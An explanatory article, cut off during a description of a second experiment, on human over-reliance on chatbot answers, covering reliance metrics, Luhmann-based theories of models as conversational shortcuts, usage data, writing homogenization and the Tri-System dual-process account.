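# Over-reliance on language model answers as mental shortcuts

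## What counts as relying too much on a language model

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them to answer questions, draft letters, summarize documents and weigh decisions. Their answers are fluent and often right, but some contain errors, such as an invented reference or an outdated rule, and these are usually worded as smoothly as the facts. Over-reliance means accepting output that is wrong, or depending on it more than its reliability warrants. Rejecting output that is right is called under-reliance.

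People get through much of the day on heuristics, rules of thumb that give a usable answer for little effort but are sometimes wrong. Saving effort this way is not a fault in itself. "Buy the brand that worked last time" is one heuristic, and "the chatbot probably knows" is another. A person who acts on the second delegates all or part of a task to the model, and may or may not put effort into verification, which means finding out whether the output is right.

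Psychologists were studying something similar to delegation before chatbots existed. In *Cognitive Offloading*, Risko and Gilbert (2016) use that term for physical actions that reduce the mental load of a task, such as tilting the head to look at a rotated picture or setting a phone reminder for an appointment. *Offloading under cognitive load* extends the idea to handing part of a demanding task to an algorithm, as a driver does with a navigation app. According to the research summarized in *Get the unbalance right*, offloading usually improves immediate performance, though people offload more than they need to. In simple cases, the person stays in charge of the result. A phone stores the time of an appointment, but its owner still decides whether to go. A chatbot can be used in this way, for example to keep a list of points for an essay, but when it supplies the essay's conclusion, it is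 less clear who is in charge.

Trust is different from reliance. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behavior, which trust guides but does not determine. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, and a clerk who distrusts a chatbot may still paste in its text to meet a deadline. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and concluded that trust ratings do not reveal whether people rely on a system appropriately. Survey answers about trust in chatbots are therefore weak evidence for or against over-reliance.

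### From cockpits to chatbots

Research on over-reliance began with automation such as autopilots and ship navigation systems. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and its crew let it drift off course for 24 hours. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named these opposite failures misuse and disuse. In the same decade *Automation*, a report to NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, described a program of experiments on what her group called automation bias. People commit an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated aid did not alert them to it. They commit a commission error when they follow a wrong directive from the aid without checking it or despite contrary evidence. Skitka compared automation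 bias to the misuse of other heuristics. Around 2020 many experiments applied these questions to AI systems that recommend a single label, such as "genuine review" or "fake review", and most of the measures now in use come from those experiments.

### Right, wrong, accepted, rejected

Researchers usually score experiments on over-reliance by sorting each of the model's answers by whether it was correct and what the user did with it.

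| | User accepts the answer | User rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Model is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate self-reliance |

Thirteen of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed report a measure of over-reliance, meaning how often people accept the model's wrong answers. That measure alone doesn't show whether using the model made people more accurate. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a person working alone answers 60 correctly. If the person accepts every answer the model gives, they accept all 20 of its errors, which is the maximum possible over-reliance, but they also raise their score from 60 to 80.

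Suppose the model and the person make their mistakes independently. Then both are right on 48 questions, only the model on 32, only the person on 12, and neither on 8. They disagree on 44, and the score depends on which answer the person chooses for those.

| What the person does | Model errors accepted | Right answers rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Always keeps their own answer | 8 | 32 | 60 |
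| Tosses a coin at each disagreement | 14 | 16 | 70 |
| Follows the model in 32 of the 44 disagreements, picked at random | 16.7 | 8.7 | 74.5 |
| Picks the right side every time | 8 | 0 | 92 |

The coin-tosser accepts six fewer errors than the person who accepts everything, and scores ten points worse. A count of accepted errors therefore cannot by itself show that reliance was excessive. It leaves out the right answers that a more suspicious person throws away, and it leaves out whether anything better was possible. To score 92, the person needs some way of telling the model's good answers from its bad ones. Without one, accepting everything is the best policy available. (The sum treats all errors alike. If one of the 20 is a drug dose, it comes out differently.)

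Skitka found a similar pattern in real people. Eighty undergraduates flew simulated flights, following a target with a joystick while responding to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. It missed six events and gave a wrong directive on six more. The gauges and the map were always accurate, and the students knew it. On average, the aided students followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives. They also missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while the unaided students missed 0.18. Yet the aided students handled 88.67 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 83.68 for the unaided students. By those figures, the aided students handled about six fewer events correctly than the unaided students where the aid was wrong or silent, but about eleven more where it was right.

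The students, though, could have done better by checking the gauges, which would have exposed every wrong directive. Their commission errors were therefore over-reliance, which is not necessarily true of the 20 accepted errors in the example. They relied on the aid too much even though they underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 81 percent when it was 94.

The table also leaves out what the person would have answered alone. On 8 of the 100 questions, the person and the model make the same mistake, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that reliance can't be inferred when the two agreed from the start. Most of the reviewed experiments therefore collect an answer before showing the advice, and ten of them use two rates. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the model's answer when they began wrong and the model is right. Relative self-reliance is how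 often they keep their own answer when they began right and the model is wrong. The person who accepts everything scores 100 percent on the first rate and zero on the second, while the coin-tosser scores 50 percent on both. The terms are not yet standard. Raees and Papangelis find that switching from a wrong answer to the model's right one is variously called "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance" and "beneficial over-reliance".

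### By outcome or by warrant

The terminology is unsettled, and there are two different ideas of what over-reliance is. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) combine both in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, where people over-rely when they use language models "beyond their warranted capabilities", accepting incorrect outputs or delegating decisions inappropriately. This pairing is still standard, for instance in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). But accepting an incorrect output is judged by the outcome, while going beyond what is warranted is judged by what the person had reason to expect. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call these standards outcome-graded and strategy-graded reliance.

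Judging reliance by its outcome can lead to the opposite conclusion from judging it by whether the user had good reason to trust the answer. Suppose a traveler asks about a visa rule, using a model that gets 99 of 100 such questions right, and accepts a wrong answer that shows no sign of error. This counts as over-reliance if we judge by outcome, but the traveler had good reason to trust the model and was unlucky. Now suppose a student hands in a proof without reading it, from a model that gets about half of such proofs wrong, and the proof happens to be correct. The student still relied far too much on the model, because its record didn't justify that trust, even though the outcome was fine.

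Experimenters mostly measure over-reliance by outcome, because they can plant a wrong answer and count who keeps it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, object that this lumps "active rational reliance" together with "passive blind compliance". They logged the clicks, scrolling and pasting of 77 people working with a chatbot built on GPT-4, now an old model, after slipping plausible misinformation into its answers. People who let little of the misinformation through tended to read the task carefully first and edit what they pasted. Those who let a lot through copied whole sections, and some of them doubted an answer, asked a follow-up question and then accepted it anyway. The researchers still sorted people by how much misinformation reached their final work, so the logs add to the outcome measure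 but don't replace it. They also quote a stricter definition, which counts accepting a wrong answer as over-reliance only if the person would have chosen better alone. In the 80/60 example, this definition lowers the count from 20 to 12.

Views differ on whether a person who accepts every answer from a very good model relies on it too much. Raees and Papangelis hold that such a person is merely complying, and that appropriate reliance requires the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. On a strict reading of warrant, if the person can see nothing that separates good answers from bad, accepting them all is the best policy and so cannot be excessive. The strict reading seems better for judging a single decision, since Raees and Papangelis's concern is more about a person's abilities than any one choice.

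Both ideas are hard to apply to chatbots, because their answers are rarely just right or wrong. A user may accept a model's argument and reject its recommendation. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that for open-ended tasks, over-reliance should mean relying on the model and failing to reach one's goal, but this definition again makes the judgment depend on luck. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, instead describe "adoption", the degree to which a text takes on the wording, structure and sentiment of a model's suggestion, without judging whether it is excessive. They gave their 47 participants only suggestions that they had checked for accuracy. *Offloading Score* (2026) bases its threshold on the user's goal and counts reliance as excessive once users' recall of the system they worked on falls below a chosen level. Its reliance score correlated only weakly with recall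 (−0.145), and one cluster of users relied heavily and remembered well, so heavy use may not be a problem when people use the tool to learn.

The term "over-reliance" may mislead. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warned that it suggests a cause when researchers have observed only an error, and that it encourages remedies, such as more training, that do not address every cause.

### How often, and on which occasions

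Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn warrant into something measurable. They look only at cases in which the person's own answer differs from the AI's, and define the reliance level as the probability that the person then follows the AI:

γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's own answer)

They compare the person with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the same information and always takes the side more likely to be right. The person over-relies if their γ is higher than the rational one. To find out what that costs, Guo and colleagues use four scores:

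- R₀, the baseline, is the better of two blanket policies, always following the AI or never doing so. In the example it is 80.
- R, the benchmark, is the rational decision-maker's score. It is 92 if the information in view settles every disagreement.
- Rᵐ is the best score open to someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the real person does, but picks the occasions perfectly.
- B is the score of the real person.

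The difference Δ = R − R₀, here 12 points, is what a perfect use of both answers adds. The person's shortfall then splits into two parts:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ

Reliance loss comes from following the model too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong occasions. A person who accepts every answer has a reliance loss of 12/12, or 1, and no discrimination loss. A person who follows the model in 32 of the 44 disagreements matches the rational rate of 73 percent, so their reliance loss is zero. But if they pick those occasions at random, they score 74.5 and have a discrimination loss of about 1.5, which leaves them worse off than the person who accepts everything, even though they rely on the model at the right rate.

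Bansal and colleagues gave people questions from the American law-school admission test, with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were, and suspected that the AI's explanations led them to over-rely on it. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that people did follow the AI more often than was rational, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions. A warning that only makes users more suspicious would not reduce that loss.

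The measure has limits. Guo and colleagues' main figures use a generous estimate of the benchmark, fitted to the same data, though they report that a coarser estimate gives the same conclusions. The experiments they reanalyzed date from 2019 to 2021 and involve a choice between two finished answers. γ cannot be calculated for someone who asks a chatbot before forming a view, because they have no answer of their own to compare with the chatbot's.

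### Confidence in what?

Discrimination matters for confidence too, where it is easy to confuse with calibration. Calibration is the match between how confident someone is and how often the answer is right. A person who feels 90 percent sure of each of ten answers and gets six right is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Discrimination is the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. A person who reports 60 percent confidence on each of 100 answers and gets 60 right has perfect calibration but no discrimination. Another person with the same score who reports 90 percent on each right answer and 80 percent on each wrong one discriminates perfectly, though their average confidence of 86 percent is far too high. Only this person's confidence helps in deciding which answers to check. Similarly, knowing that a model is right 80 percent of the time doesn't help identify which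 answers are wrong.

What the confidence is about also matters. Ibrahim and colleagues list how correct people think the model is, how correct they think they are themselves, and the stakes as separate influences on reliance. Confidence in work done with the model's help is different again. Suppose the person in the example correctly rates the model at 80 percent, then overrules some of its answers and believes 90 percent of the finished set is right. If the overruling was no better than the coin-tosser's, the true figure is 70 percent. The person has judged the model accurately but is 20 points too confident in the finished work.

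There are four competing accounts of why people accept a language model's answers without checking them. According to the systems-theory account, a reply succeeds when the conversation can continue from it (its connectability), whether or not it is true. According to the dual-process account, a ready answer lets people skip slow, deliberate thinking. At the extreme, they adopt the answer as their own with minimal scrutiny, which Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender. According to the rational-choice account, people check only when they expect checking to be worth the effort, so accepting an answer unchecked can be sensible. According to the fluency account, readers take smooth wording as a sign of knowledge and feel that they have less to check.

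## The systems-theory view of models as conversational shortcuts

Much of what people ask of a chatbot, such as a tactful email or a meeting agenda, can be useful but can't be true or false in the way that an answer about a visa rule can. Murat Sariyar (2026), in *Large language models as cognitive shortcuts*, starts from tasks of this kind. He objects to the popular description of model output as "bullshit", meaning text produced without regard for truth, because it doesn't explain why people find so much of the output useful. He calls language models General Cognitive Shortcuts, or GECOS, because they save people the work of finding an acceptable next thing to say. The term describes a model's role in a conversation, whether or not the model understands anything.

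### Luhmann's four steps

Sariyar builds the account on the work of Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998), a German sociologist who held that society consists of communications rather than of people. As the sociologist Elena Esposito (2017) explains in *Artificial Communication*, Luhmann thought communication happens when someone takes another person's behavior as a message and draws information from it. If a man waves a fly away and a neighbor thinks he is waving goodbye, the two have communicated. Luhmann did not require, as most theories do, that a thought in one head reach another, since nobody can look into two heads and compare.

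That leaves the problem of how a conversation starts. Luhmann calls something contingent if it is neither necessary nor impossible, so it could have turned out otherwise. He calls it double contingency when two people meet and each could act in many ways, each decides partly by what the other does, and both know this. Taken literally, this is a deadlock, with each person waiting for the other to act, but in practice somebody breaks it by nodding or saying hello.

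A greeting breaks the deadlock because people have expectations about expectations. They expect others to reply politely, and they also expect that others expect the same of them. This second kind of expectation lets people coordinate without knowing each other's thoughts. A job applicant ends her letter with "I look forward to hearing from you" because she expects the employer to expect it, whether or not she looks forward to the reply.

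Her closing line is also connectable, meaning the other side can carry on from it. This is separate from whether the line is true. People can talk for ten minutes after a false remark about the weather, and a true remark can end a conversation if it is irrelevant.

Still, any connectable remark could have been different, and someone can always ask why it wasn't. Luhmann's answer is the contingency formula, a reference that makes one choice acceptable for now without fully justifying it. Sariyar's examples are divine will, legal authority and scientific method. A judge who cites a statute does not have to prove that the statute is just. The formula works if people can organize their expectations around it.

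Sariyar then asks how much of this survives when one side is a language model.

| Luhmann's concept | Between two people | Between a person and a model |
|---|---|---|
| Double contingency | Each could act otherwise, and both know it | Imitated: the model has no freedom of its own, but the user behaves as if it did |
| Expectations about expectations | Each anticipates what the other expects | Imitated: patterns learned from text stand in for anticipation |
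| Connectability | The other person can continue from the remark | Real: the user can answer the text, edit it or send it |
| Contingency formula | A shared reference, such as the law, makes a choice acceptable for now | Performed, according to Sariyar, by the plausible draft itself |

As evidence that users take part in the imitation, he points to how they respond to a bad answer. They rarely blame the chatbot as they would a colleague. Instead, they rephrase the request and add the missing context, as if they had misjudged what a conversation partner needed to hear.

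The comparison with a contingency formula is the weakest step in Sariyar's argument. Someone who loses a lawsuit can point to the law to explain the result, and other people will usually accept that as a reason. "The chatbot worded it that way" doesn't give other people a reason to accept a result. A plausible draft usefully ends the user's own hesitation, but a coin toss can do that too. Sariyar concedes part of this when he writes that the shortcut works through plausibility rather than truth or authority. A model would become a contingency formula in Luhmann's full sense only where people treated its answer as settling a matter between them.

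Sariyar also borrows from the philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who held that sense is an event on the surface of language, not something stored in a speaker's mind. When a model rewords a resignation letter, the new wording can change what the writer feels able to say, even though the model meant nothing by it. Text that only strings together stock phrases has no such effect, even if it is easy to continue from.

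### Declining an invitation

Sariyar's main example is a user who wants to decline a request to collaborate and stay on good terms. The model's first draft is fluent and generic. The user asks for a warmer tone, then a shorter message, then more emphasis on working together in future. Each time, the user immediately recognizes the new version as something a professional might send. The model has no information about the colleague or the reason for the refusal, and it doesn't need any to produce an acceptable message.

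The model supplies the form (wording, order and tone), and the user supplies the commitment by deciding to refuse, choosing among the versions and sending one. Every request for a change is a choice, so in Sariyar's view responsibility moves further toward the user with every round.

The emphasis on future work shows where this can go wrong. Suppose the last draft contains the sentence "I would love to revisit this next year." The sentence fits the situation, but the model has no information about whether the user wants to revisit the work. A user who leaves it in because it reads well has made an offer they may not mean, and in a year the colleague may take it up. A fact-check would not catch this, and neither would the usual measure of over-reliance, which counts accepted errors.

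The example also assumes a user who makes an effort. Someone who types one line and sends the first draft is just as responsible for the message but has chosen almost nothing in it. Sariyar recognizes this case when he discusses authorship, and compares it to a teacher who gives a student a single instruction and then claims the student's work. Yet he also writes that users rarely treat outputs as final products, and he supports this only with his examples. The wholesale copying that Liu and colleagues logged suggests otherwise. Luhmann's vocabulary also fits the participants in their study who questioned an answer and then accepted it anyway. The follow-up repaired the conversation, and once the conversation was running again, the doubt was gone, though nobody had checked anything.

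### What the shortcut costs

Sariyar derives three risks from the same property that makes models useful, the ease of carrying on from what they produce.

Over-reliance, in his account, means letting that ease replace evaluation, especially under time pressure or mental load. A user drafting an email reasonably stops when the text is good enough to send, but stopping at the same point is dangerous when the user asks about a drug interaction. The chatbot answers both requests in the same window and in the same manner, so nothing in the exchange marks the change. The "general" in GECOS matters because people can take a language model from brainstorming, where a bad idea does no harm, straight to a decision that needs evidence, whereas a calculator is a shortcut only for sums.

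The second risk is what Sariyar calls normative flattening, a term he uses for two different things. In one passage it means that connectability replaces justification, so that people no longer distinguish a well-founded claim from one that merely moves the discussion along. In another it means that writing drifts toward common templates and away from idiosyncratic or dissenting expression. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other, because either can happen alone. For example, a department could write every report in identical prose and still check every figure, while a group of very original essayists could all stop checking their figures.

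The third risk is mistaking a smooth workflow for knowledge. Many chatbots now search the web and attach sources, and companies add further automatic checks. Sariyar argues that such checks constrain the model's output but do not make it able to believe or perceive. Suppose an office has a system that drafts market reports, formats the citations and flags missing fields. After fifty reports without a malfunction, the staff have good evidence that the system runs reliably, but much less evidence that the market figures are right, because none of the checks covered the figures.

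Sariyar thinks some uses carry more of these risks than others. Someone who asks for ten possible titles knows that most will be mediocre, and picks one. A learner who asks for an explanation suited to a five-year-old gets an introduction to the subject, and goes wrong only if they mistake the simplified version for the whole subject.

### Partner, system or shortcut

Esposito applied Luhmann's theory to algorithms in a 2017 article, years before ChatGPT. She argues that successful algorithms reproduce the ability to communicate, not intelligence, and calls the result artificial communication. Communication in Luhmann's sense doesn't require shared thoughts, so a partner without thoughts can take part as long as it can surprise the user with a reply to the user's own request. She cites Luhmann's box of index cards, which he had linked so densely over decades that a query could turn up connections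 he had never explicitly stored. He described the box, half in jest, as someone he communicated with.

In *Answer engines and other communication partners*, a more recent work, Esposito applies this to chatbots. She points out that people using a search engine communicate with whoever wrote the pages it finds, whereas people using a chatbot communicate with the chatbot itself. That goes further than Sariyar, who describes the model as an operator that offers candidate continuations and avoids treating it as a partner. Both agree that the model understands nothing and that understanding is the wrong thing to ask about, but they disagree about whether the user has a communication partner.

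Because of this difference, Sariyar and Esposito expect users to respond to errors differently. Sariyar says that users treat a poor answer as a misalignment and adjust their request. Esposito observes that people blame the sources or the person who searched when a search engine gives an inadequate answer, but when a language model gives one, they say that it hallucinates, which puts the fault in the model. Both may be right about different errors, since users tend to try a new prompt when a reply has the wrong tone and complain when it contains an invented court case. But users notice the wrong tone without effort, while they have to look up the case to discover that it was invented. If most people correct only the errors that disturb the conversation, they may think that a few rounds of prompting have made an answer accurate when the prompting has only made it fit the conversation.

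Esposito is also more hopeful about users. She cites research suggesting that people distinguish, knowingly or not, between kinds of communication, and return to a search engine when they care who said something and in what words. She describes the main protection as choosing the right partner, as one would choose a doctor over a comedian for medical advice. She attributes invented facts to the way chatbots take part in communication. In her account, a chatbot has to respond to every request, even when its data are inadequate, and has no access to reality to check its response against. "Has to" is too strong, since chatbots sometimes decline to answer. Esposito (2025), in *Beyond Artificial Intelligence*, adds that readers always produce their own information from a text, whoever or whatever wrote it. This makes the reader responsible for the result, much as Sariyar's user is.

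Zönnchen, Dzhimova and Socher (2025), in *From intelligence to autopoiesis*, look for what Luhmann calls re-entry in language models and do not find it. Luhmann thought that minds and societies are autopoietic, or self-producing, in that thoughts arise only from earlier thoughts and communications only from earlier communications. Re-entry occurs when such a system applies the distinction between itself and its surroundings within itself, as when a person wonders whether a fear comes from the situation or from their own mood. On his theory, nothing can make sense of anything without re-entry. A model can generate the sentence "Is this step correct?", but it does so because the sentence is a likely continuation, and Zönnchen and colleagues see no sign that it examines its own operations in the process. They are very skeptical that models will ever do this, though they don't rule it out.

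Sariyar lists the article by Zönnchen and colleagues among those that treat models as "quasi-autopoietic or already socially coupled systems", and he says that such accounts make the interaction look more closed than it is. "Quasi-autopoietic" doesn't fit the article, which concludes that models compute but don't think or communicate on their own account. That is close to Sariyar's own position. "Already socially coupled" fits better, and here they disagree. Zönnchen and colleagues argue that training ties a model to society, because the training text records choices people have already made about what to say, and the model feeds those choices back into new conversations. Sariyar emphasizes the single exchange, which is provisional and which the user can end at any time.

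The two views explain flattened writing differently. A demanding user can avoid it if it comes from users who accept the first thing that works, but if it comes from the training text, even a demanding user starts from drafts that lean toward what most people have already written.

### What people actually ask for

Sariyar acknowledges that his article contains no data. He says his examples are not evidence for causal claims, and he offers the framework as a source of hypotheses. However, he assumes that people use models mainly to give form to something rather than to consult them as authorities, and this assumption can be checked.

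*How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, is the best-known usage study. It sorted a sample of messages by topic and purpose, and found that practical guidance, information-seeking and writing together made up nearly 80 percent of conversations. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of the study, puts guidance at 28.3 percent, writing at 28.1 percent and information-seeking at 21.3 percent. The study also divided messages into three types, which United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* reports as 49 percent "asking" for information or advice, 40 percent "doing", where the user wants the model to produce something, and 11 percent "expressing" a feeling or view.

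Judging by these figures, the premise is false for use as a whole. Guidance and information-seeking make up 49.6 percent, well ahead of writing, and for those requests it usually matters whether the answer is right. The premise fits work use much better, since 56 percent of messages there were "doing" and about 40 percent concerned writing. In about two-thirds of writing requests, at work and elsewhere, users asked the model to edit, critique, translate or otherwise rework text they had provided. This strongly supports Sariyar's picture of the user as an editor who already has something to say.

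Those figures cover 2025, and newer ones show the same divide. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that requests to carry out a task or produce something are over twice as common at work as elsewhere. Outside work, asking is still the largest category. The trend at work is less favorable to Sariyar. Creating written and visual material was still the leading work use in the first quarter of 2026, but OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) found that its share had been falling and listed information retrieval among the fastest-growing workplace tasks.

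These numbers all come from individual accounts. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out company accounts and the coding agent Codex, so OpenAI warns that it probably understates business and technical use. Including the omitted data would raise the share of "doing", but it wouldn't necessarily support Sariyar's argument, because much of that work is programming, and code that reads well may still fail when run.

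His claim that people use the shortcut for everything has some support. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) followed a sample of new users and sorted their messages into 53 kinds of task. Six months after signing up, they had tried twice as many kinds as in their first 28 days. But the count is cumulative, so it can't fall, and it doesn't measure whether users trust the model equally with every kind of task.

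His claim that people refine drafts over several rounds has less support. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models, classified 39 percent of conversations as "directive" in September 2025, up from 27 percent in its first report that year. In a directive conversation, the user hands over a whole task with little back-and-forth. Those users may still edit the result elsewhere, but they are not doing what the person who declines the collaboration does.

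The usage figures are evidence against Sariyar's premise, but they make his warning more important. If half of all messages are requests for information or advice, then people very often need true answers from a tool that is good at producing replies that a conversation can continue from. The figures can't show why people accept the answers they get.

### Do people's texts grow more alike?

Experiments support the claim that expression drifts toward common templates. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2024) had people write argumentative essays without help, with the original GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version OpenAI had tuned using human ratings of its answers. Essays written with InstructGPT resembled one another more and were less varied in wording and content. Essays written with GPT-3 showed no significant loss of variety. Most of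 the loss came from the text InstructGPT contributed, while the passages people wrote themselves were no less varied than unaided writing. Both models are several generations old.

The difference between the two models is evidence about what causes the flattening. Sariyar says that shortcuts pull writing toward templates that are already common, which suggests that learning from a mass of ordinary text would be enough to produce the effect. GPT-3 had learned from such text and did not produce it. The tuned model had also learned which answers people rate highly, which fits better with another part of his account, that models approximate what people expect to be expected. One comparison between two old models isn't conclusive, but it suggests that flattening depends on how developers train a model and isn't an inevitable result of using one.

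Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) tested whose style the drift favors in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They asked 118 people from India and the United States to write about cultural topics, with or without a model's suggestions. With suggestions, the Indian participants' writing moved toward Western styles, both in how they wrote and what they wrote about. This is close to Sariyar's prediction, since the common template here is one group's habit and another group gives up its own.

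In both experiments, the model offered text while people were writing. Most writing requests to ChatGPT are for reworking text the user has already written. The loss of variety could be smaller in those cases because the user's ideas come first, or larger because the model can rewrite every sentence. Neither experiment shows whether people stop asking if a claim is justified, which is the other meaning of flattening.

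Theory also gives a reason to doubt that connectability alone makes texts alike. *Romancing the programmes* (2026) uses Luhmann's theory to discuss an exchange in which a user relayed interpretations of code poems between ChatGPT and Gemini. It proposes that two programs which keep responding to each other need not converge, and may settle into distinct positions. The exchange illustrates this proposal but does not test it. Within these limits the reasoning is sound, because an objection is at least as easy to continue from as an agreement. Sariyar therefore needs a further assumption, about which continuations models offer or which ones users pick, to conclude that connectability makes texts alike.

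### What result would count against it

The account risks explaining everything, because whenever a user accepts an answer, one can say afterward that the answer was connectable. Sariyar wants his framework to avoid attributing beliefs to models, explain why people find the output usable, and guide action. These standards don't remove the risk, since a framework could meet all three and still be wrong about why people accept false answers.

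A fair test would measure connectability in advance. Researchers could ask one group of people how easily they could go on from each reply in a set, then show the same replies to a second group who need them for a task. The set would include true and false replies, with some of each fitting the request closely and others fitting it poorly. If Sariyar is right, the second group should mostly accept the replies that fit, true or false. If they accepted true replies far more often than false ones that fit equally well, they would be using some information that his account leaves out. If fit made no difference to what they accepted, his central claim would be wrong.

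The same experiment could separate his account from the one based on fluent wording. It could compare a clumsy, misspelled reply that is connectable because it addresses exactly what the user asked with a polished paragraph that misses the point and is hard to continue from. Sariyar's account implies that people will take up the clumsy reply and rephrase their request after the polished one. If they accepted the polished paragraph instead, the cause would be its fluent wording rather than how well it continues the conversation.

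## The dual-process view of handing judgment to the model

Sariyar's account covers the exchange between a user and a model, but not what happens in the user's mind when they accept an answer. To explain that, researchers have turned to dual-process theory, which psychologists have long used to explain other careless answers. The theory divides thinking into two types, which Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* made famous as System 1 and System 2. System 1 is fast, automatic and almost effortless, while System 2 is slow and deliberate, and people struggle to do two things with it at once. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), Gideon Nave of the Wharton School explains the difference with two arithmetic problems. "Four" comes to mind as soon as someone hears "two plus two", but 1,347 times 12 takes work, and a person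 who would do it for $100 may not do it for nothing.

Most people can do a long sum, but they avoid it because thinking takes effort. Psychologists call people "cognitive misers" because they habitually save that effort. In most versions of dual-process theory, System 1 produces an answer, and the person uses System 2 to check it only if they feel some doubt or have a strong enough reason to get the answer right.

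The Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005, measures whether people check the first answer that comes to mind. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the person has to give the price of the ball. "Ten cents" comes to mind at once, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20, so the right answer is five cents. Checking takes a few seconds of arithmetic, so psychologists usually treat a wrong answer as a sign that the person didn't check, rather than that they couldn't.

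### A third system, outside the head

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, argue that dual-process theory is incomplete because it assumes that all thinking happens inside a brain. Their Tri-System Theory adds System 3, reasoning that a machine does for a person. It is external, automated, dependent on the data that went into it, and responsive to what the user types. Nave points out that System 3 combines features of the other two, since a chatbot's answer looks worked out, like a product of System 2, but requires as little effort from the user as System 1.

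With a chatbot at hand, a person can reach an answer to the bat-and-ball question in several ways:

| Route | What does the thinking | The bat-and-ball question |
|---|---|---|
| Intuition | System 1 | "Ten cents" comes to mind, and the person writes it down |
| Deliberation | System 2, after a doubt | The person adds up the prices, notices the error and works out five cents |
| Offloading | System 2, with the model's help | The person asks the model, checks that its prices fit the question, and answers |
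| Surrender | The model, after a brief first reaction | The person reads the question, asks the model and copies its answer unchecked |
| Autopilot | The model alone | The person pastes in the question unread and copies the answer |

Shaw and Nave also allow for mixed routes, such as rejecting the model's answer first and finding reasons afterward. Their main distinction is between offloading, where a person hands over some of a task as part of their own plan for solving it, and surrender, where they stop reasoning and adopt the model's judgment as their own. Shaw and Nave think surrender goes beyond ordinary effort-saving, because control over the answer passes to the machine and the person may not notice.

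Nave and his coauthor, Steven Shaw, don't regard surrender as irrational in itself. Deferring to a system that is more accurate than the person may be the best policy, and Nave said on the call that surrendering makes sense when the AI is right. Shaw was more worried about people sliding from one route into the other. He suggested that someone who gets good code from a model may start to trust it on mental health, where its error rate could be quite different.

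The theory predicts that people who surrender their judgment to the model will rarely override it, will feel confident even when they are wrong, and will give shorter justifications. Participants in the experiments gave numbers rather than justifications, so the results test only the first two predictions.

### Seven trick questions and a rigged chatbot

For Study 1, Shaw and Nave brought 359 people into a university laboratory and gave each of them seven reworded questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Of these, 121 worked alone. The other 238 could use or ignore an on-screen chatbot that ran on GPT-4o, now an old model. If someone asked about the current question, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each question, with a short, confident explanation. On any other subject it behaved normally.

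People consulted the chatbot on 54.4 percent of the questions where it was accurate and 52.8 percent of those where it was faulty. When they consulted it, they followed accurate advice 92.7 percent of the time and faulty advice 79.8 percent of the time, so they distinguished good advice from bad only slightly.

People working alone answered 45.8 percent of the questions correctly. The chatbot group answered 71.0 percent correctly when the advice was accurate and 31.5 percent when it was faulty. Everyone rated their confidence once, at the end, and the average was 65.3 for people working alone and 77.0 for those with the chatbot. Confidence was not significantly lower among people who received faulty advice on more questions. Because half of the advice was faulty, the chatbot group got about 51 percent right overall. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 26 points, compared with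 about 20 for people working alone.

If people who did not consult the chatbot did exactly as well as the unaided group, and those who consulted it followed it at the rates above, accuracy would be 71.3 percent with accurate advice. With faulty advice it would be 32.3 percent, assuming everyone who overrode a bad answer then found the right one. Both figures are within a point of the observed ones. Shaw and Nave write that the chatbot's "presence displaced internal reasoning", but the change in accuracy came from consulting it, and its presence alone seems to have had very little effect.

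### Thirty seconds, or twenty cents

Study 2 tested whether a deadline makes people rely on the model more. All 485 participants could use the chatbot on every question except one, which they answered alone as a baseline. Of these participants, 228 had only 30 seconds per question. On the unaided question, the deadline cut accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 percent, as dual-process theory predicts.

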